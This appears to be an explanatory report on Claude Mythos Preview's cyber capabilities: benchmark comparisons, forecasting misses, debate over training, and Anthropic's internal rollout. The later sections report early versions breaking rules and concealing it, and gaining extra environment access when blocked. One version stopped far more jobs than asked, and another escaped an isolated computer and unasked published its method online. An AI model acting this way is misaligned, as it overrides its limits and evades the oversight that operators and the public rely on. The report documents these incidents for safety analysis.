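Several groups compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the result as a step up in a field where models were already improving rapidly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds results on exploiting flaws in Firefox and on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng,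 Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on two harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack, complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Same attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
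| ExploitGym, working exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits for 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |

The first two rows describe the same attempts. The ability went from absent to present if only complete attacks count, but the share of steps completed rose from half to about two-thirds. Ten attempts are also too few to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete the attack.

The Firefox result is the most dramatic, but almost every success used the same two flaws. Although Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes to start from and five attempts at each, the test was much closer to two problems than to 250. A model that learns to exploit just one of these flaws can greatly raise its score. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

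ExploitBench gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements on the way to a full exploit. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onward got part of the way to exploiting them. Only Mythos Preview produced full exploits under the standard conditions. Partial credit shows progress that a count of full exploits would miss, but a wide gap remains between Mythos Preview and the next-best model.

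Another benchmark measures how much money a model could steal in simulated attacks on financial software. Scores doubled every 1.1 months for Anthropic's earlier models and every 0.7 months for its models since Opus 4.5. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a continuation of the earlier trend, although the later doubling time is considerably shorter.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best overall estimate of the jump. The research group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead. If the trend had continued, a model as strong as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026. That is a large jump for the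 field, but models had been approaching this level for some time.

The estimate applies to the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, and some people who doubted that Mythos Preview was special were relying on tests of that earlier version. AISI later tested a newer version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. Some of the improvement that people attribute to a new model therefore happened between versions of the same model.

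"Cyber ability" covers at least two abilities here, finding flaws and writing exploits, and the evidence for an abrupt jump is much better for writing exploits. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

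Anthropic also reported an upward bend in its models' general ability. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into an index, plotted its own leading models by date, and fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model onward. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was chosen. If the last of the three is chosen, the second line is fitted to just two models. Anthropic adds that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the result.

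The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the bend should surprise nobody, because Mythos Preview is larger than the earlier Opus and Sonnet models. A newer, larger model should sit above a trend drawn through smaller ones. Suppose an index rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in computation, and a company releases a model every six months, each using twice the computation of the last. The index then rises by about 3 points per release. If the next model uses eight times the computation instead, the index rises by about 9 points. The slope over time triples, which is within Anthropic's range, even though the relation between computation and ability is the same.

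This is a good reason not to treat the bend as a new rate of progress, because a company can't multiply its computation by eight every six months for long. But the jump is just as large for people who have to deal with the model. Mowshowitz accepts this, and regards the new ability to train usefully at that size as "effectively a trend break". Size may not fully explain the jump. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its researchers, which it keeps secret. Without those details or the model's size, outsiders can't tell whether, or how far, Mythos Preview departs from a scaling curve.

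### What forecasters could have known

Two sets of dated estimates from before April 2026 show what a careful forecaster could have said.

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* extended past trends on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It forecast scores of 55% to 66% in January 2026, depending on how much effort went into elicitation, and a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. This result came about eight months before the central forecast date for 90%, at the start of the interval. An earlier model may have passed 90% even sooner.

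Like METR, AISI tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, but it uses cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

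The size of the miss is hard to measure. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. This comparison probably exaggerates the surprise, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line and six tasks is a very small sample. Epoch AI's figure of seven months is based on more evidence.

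Both sets of estimates correctly implied that cyber ability would keep improving fast, and AISI had noticed the acceleration two months before the announcement. But the estimates were too low for the level the best model would reach by April. Mowshowitz reaches much the same verdict, writing that something like Mythos Preview was expected "soonish" but that its timing and suddenness were a surprise. However, Mowshowitz wrote this after the event, without a dated forecast to check it against.

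A perfect forecast for Cybench would still have missed the ability that worried Anthropic most, writing exploits for a real browser. A score of 100% on competition puzzles doesn't show whether a model can do this. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, so someone extending that record would have predicted more failure. The two successes were a useful warning that the true rate wasn't zero, but they didn't show how fast it would rise. ExploitBench's partial credit might have helped, but the benchmark didn't exist until after the announcement.

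Anthropic's employees also had more evidence to forecast from than outsiders did. The company had seen signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, and employees had been using an early version since late February 2026. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but anyone forecasting from published results was relying on evidence about the previous model.

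### Whether Anthropic trained the model for it

Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not "explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI likewise thinks that AI cyber abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress.

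The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects otherwise, proposing in a blog post that Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a company seriously trained on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning. Attacks suit this method very well because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic also already had the equipment for training models on programming tasks. Millidge also points to the pattern of results, with huge gains in cyber ability, substantial gains in programming and smaller ones in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a spike like that usually comes from training aimed at the skill. Millidge calls the post highly speculative and claims no inside information.

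The uneven gains are weaker evidence than they look, because a spike in exploit writing could come from a fairly even improvement in the skills behind it. An exploit often takes many steps, and, as with the 20-step task earlier, a modest improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. The same improvement would help much less on ordinary coding tasks with fewer steps.

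The differences between versions of Mythos Preview give Millidge some support. The later version probably began from the same initial training on text, in which case further training accounts for its better cyber results. But that training could have consisted of general programming tasks, so the better results don't show that Anthropic trained the model on attacks. AISI's opinion doesn't settle the question either, because tests of what a model can do can't show what its developer rewarded in training.

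The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that training taught some of these skills indirectly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the model sometimes gained extra access to its computing environment during training when something blocked it, and that similar behaviour was sometimes wrongly rewarded. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could therefore have given the model some practice at getting round restrictions, without anyone setting out to teach it cyberattacks. It is unknown whether this contributed much to its ability to write exploits.

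Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing a list of its training tasks and the share that involved security. An experiment would be better. Researchers could take a model after its initial training, then train one copy further on security tasks and another on an equal amount of other programming. Carlini and colleagues' explanation would be right if both copies learned to write exploits about equally well, and Millidge's would be right if only the first did. Millidge also predicts that openly available models could reach a similar level within a year with the right training. If they do, that will show such training is enough, though not that Anthropic used it.

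Neither explanation would make the ability emergent in the physicist's sense, because both are about how the network's parameters got their values, not whether its inner workings have a compact description. The closest evidence for such a description in the system card is an analysis of internal activity during episodes in which early versions broke rules and covered it up. Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. These patterns may eventually help to predict misconduct, but they don't explain how the model writes an exploit.

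The answer matters more for forecasting. If Millidge is right, a company can expect a jump in cyber ability when it decides to train for one, and outsiders can expect one when such training becomes common. If Carlini and colleagues are right, any company that makes its models much better at programming should expect them to write better exploits too, even if it doesn't want that.

### When Anthropic found out

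Before general release, Anthropic learned from testing what it hadn't learned from forecasts about the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it limited access because of the test results, although its safety policy didn't require it to. The argument about risky deployment therefore doesn't describe the company's position when it decided about public release.

Cyber ability is unusually easy to detect, however, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and software can automatically check most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues looked for. Even so, Mythos Preview did so well on most of Anthropic's existing cyber tests that they no longer showed how capable it was, and the team had to test it on real software to find out. Other dangers are harder to test. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be confident about whether the model could significantly help someone with basic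 training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Withholding one model also delays public access to similar abilities for only a limited time. By 13 May, Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a comparable model was already generally available. Epoch AI's later index shows the April version of Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Still, the public had access to something close to the early version of Mythos Preview about five weeks after the announcement.

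Anthropic seems to have let employees use Mythos Preview before most of the testing that revealed its full cyber ability. Employees got access on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as coming from "the past month". The company used to give employees access to a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Because this one seemed so capable, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review, in which a small group ran about a dozen sets of checks for dangerous behaviour. The group found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

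The review also missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it stopped every similar job on the system, despite warnings to be careful. In another, a simulated user told it to break out of an isolated computer and contact a researcher. It did both, then, without being asked, published details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic acknowledges it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally.

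Anthropic had underestimated both the model's tendencies and what its ability made possible. By the company's measures, even the early versions misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6. But they could do more damage when they misbehaved, and employees gave them longer tasks with less supervision. Such long sessions were hard to reproduce in the review, and rare behaviour is unlikely to appear in a single day of testing.

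Anthropic normally takes some reassurance from the record of its earlier models, but it gave that record less weight here because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. It eventually discovered the problem by monitoring real use of the model during internal deployment, and it added new training tasks that penalized such behaviour. It considers the final version greatly improved.

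In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for any earlier model. It has since released stronger models. After several disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low.
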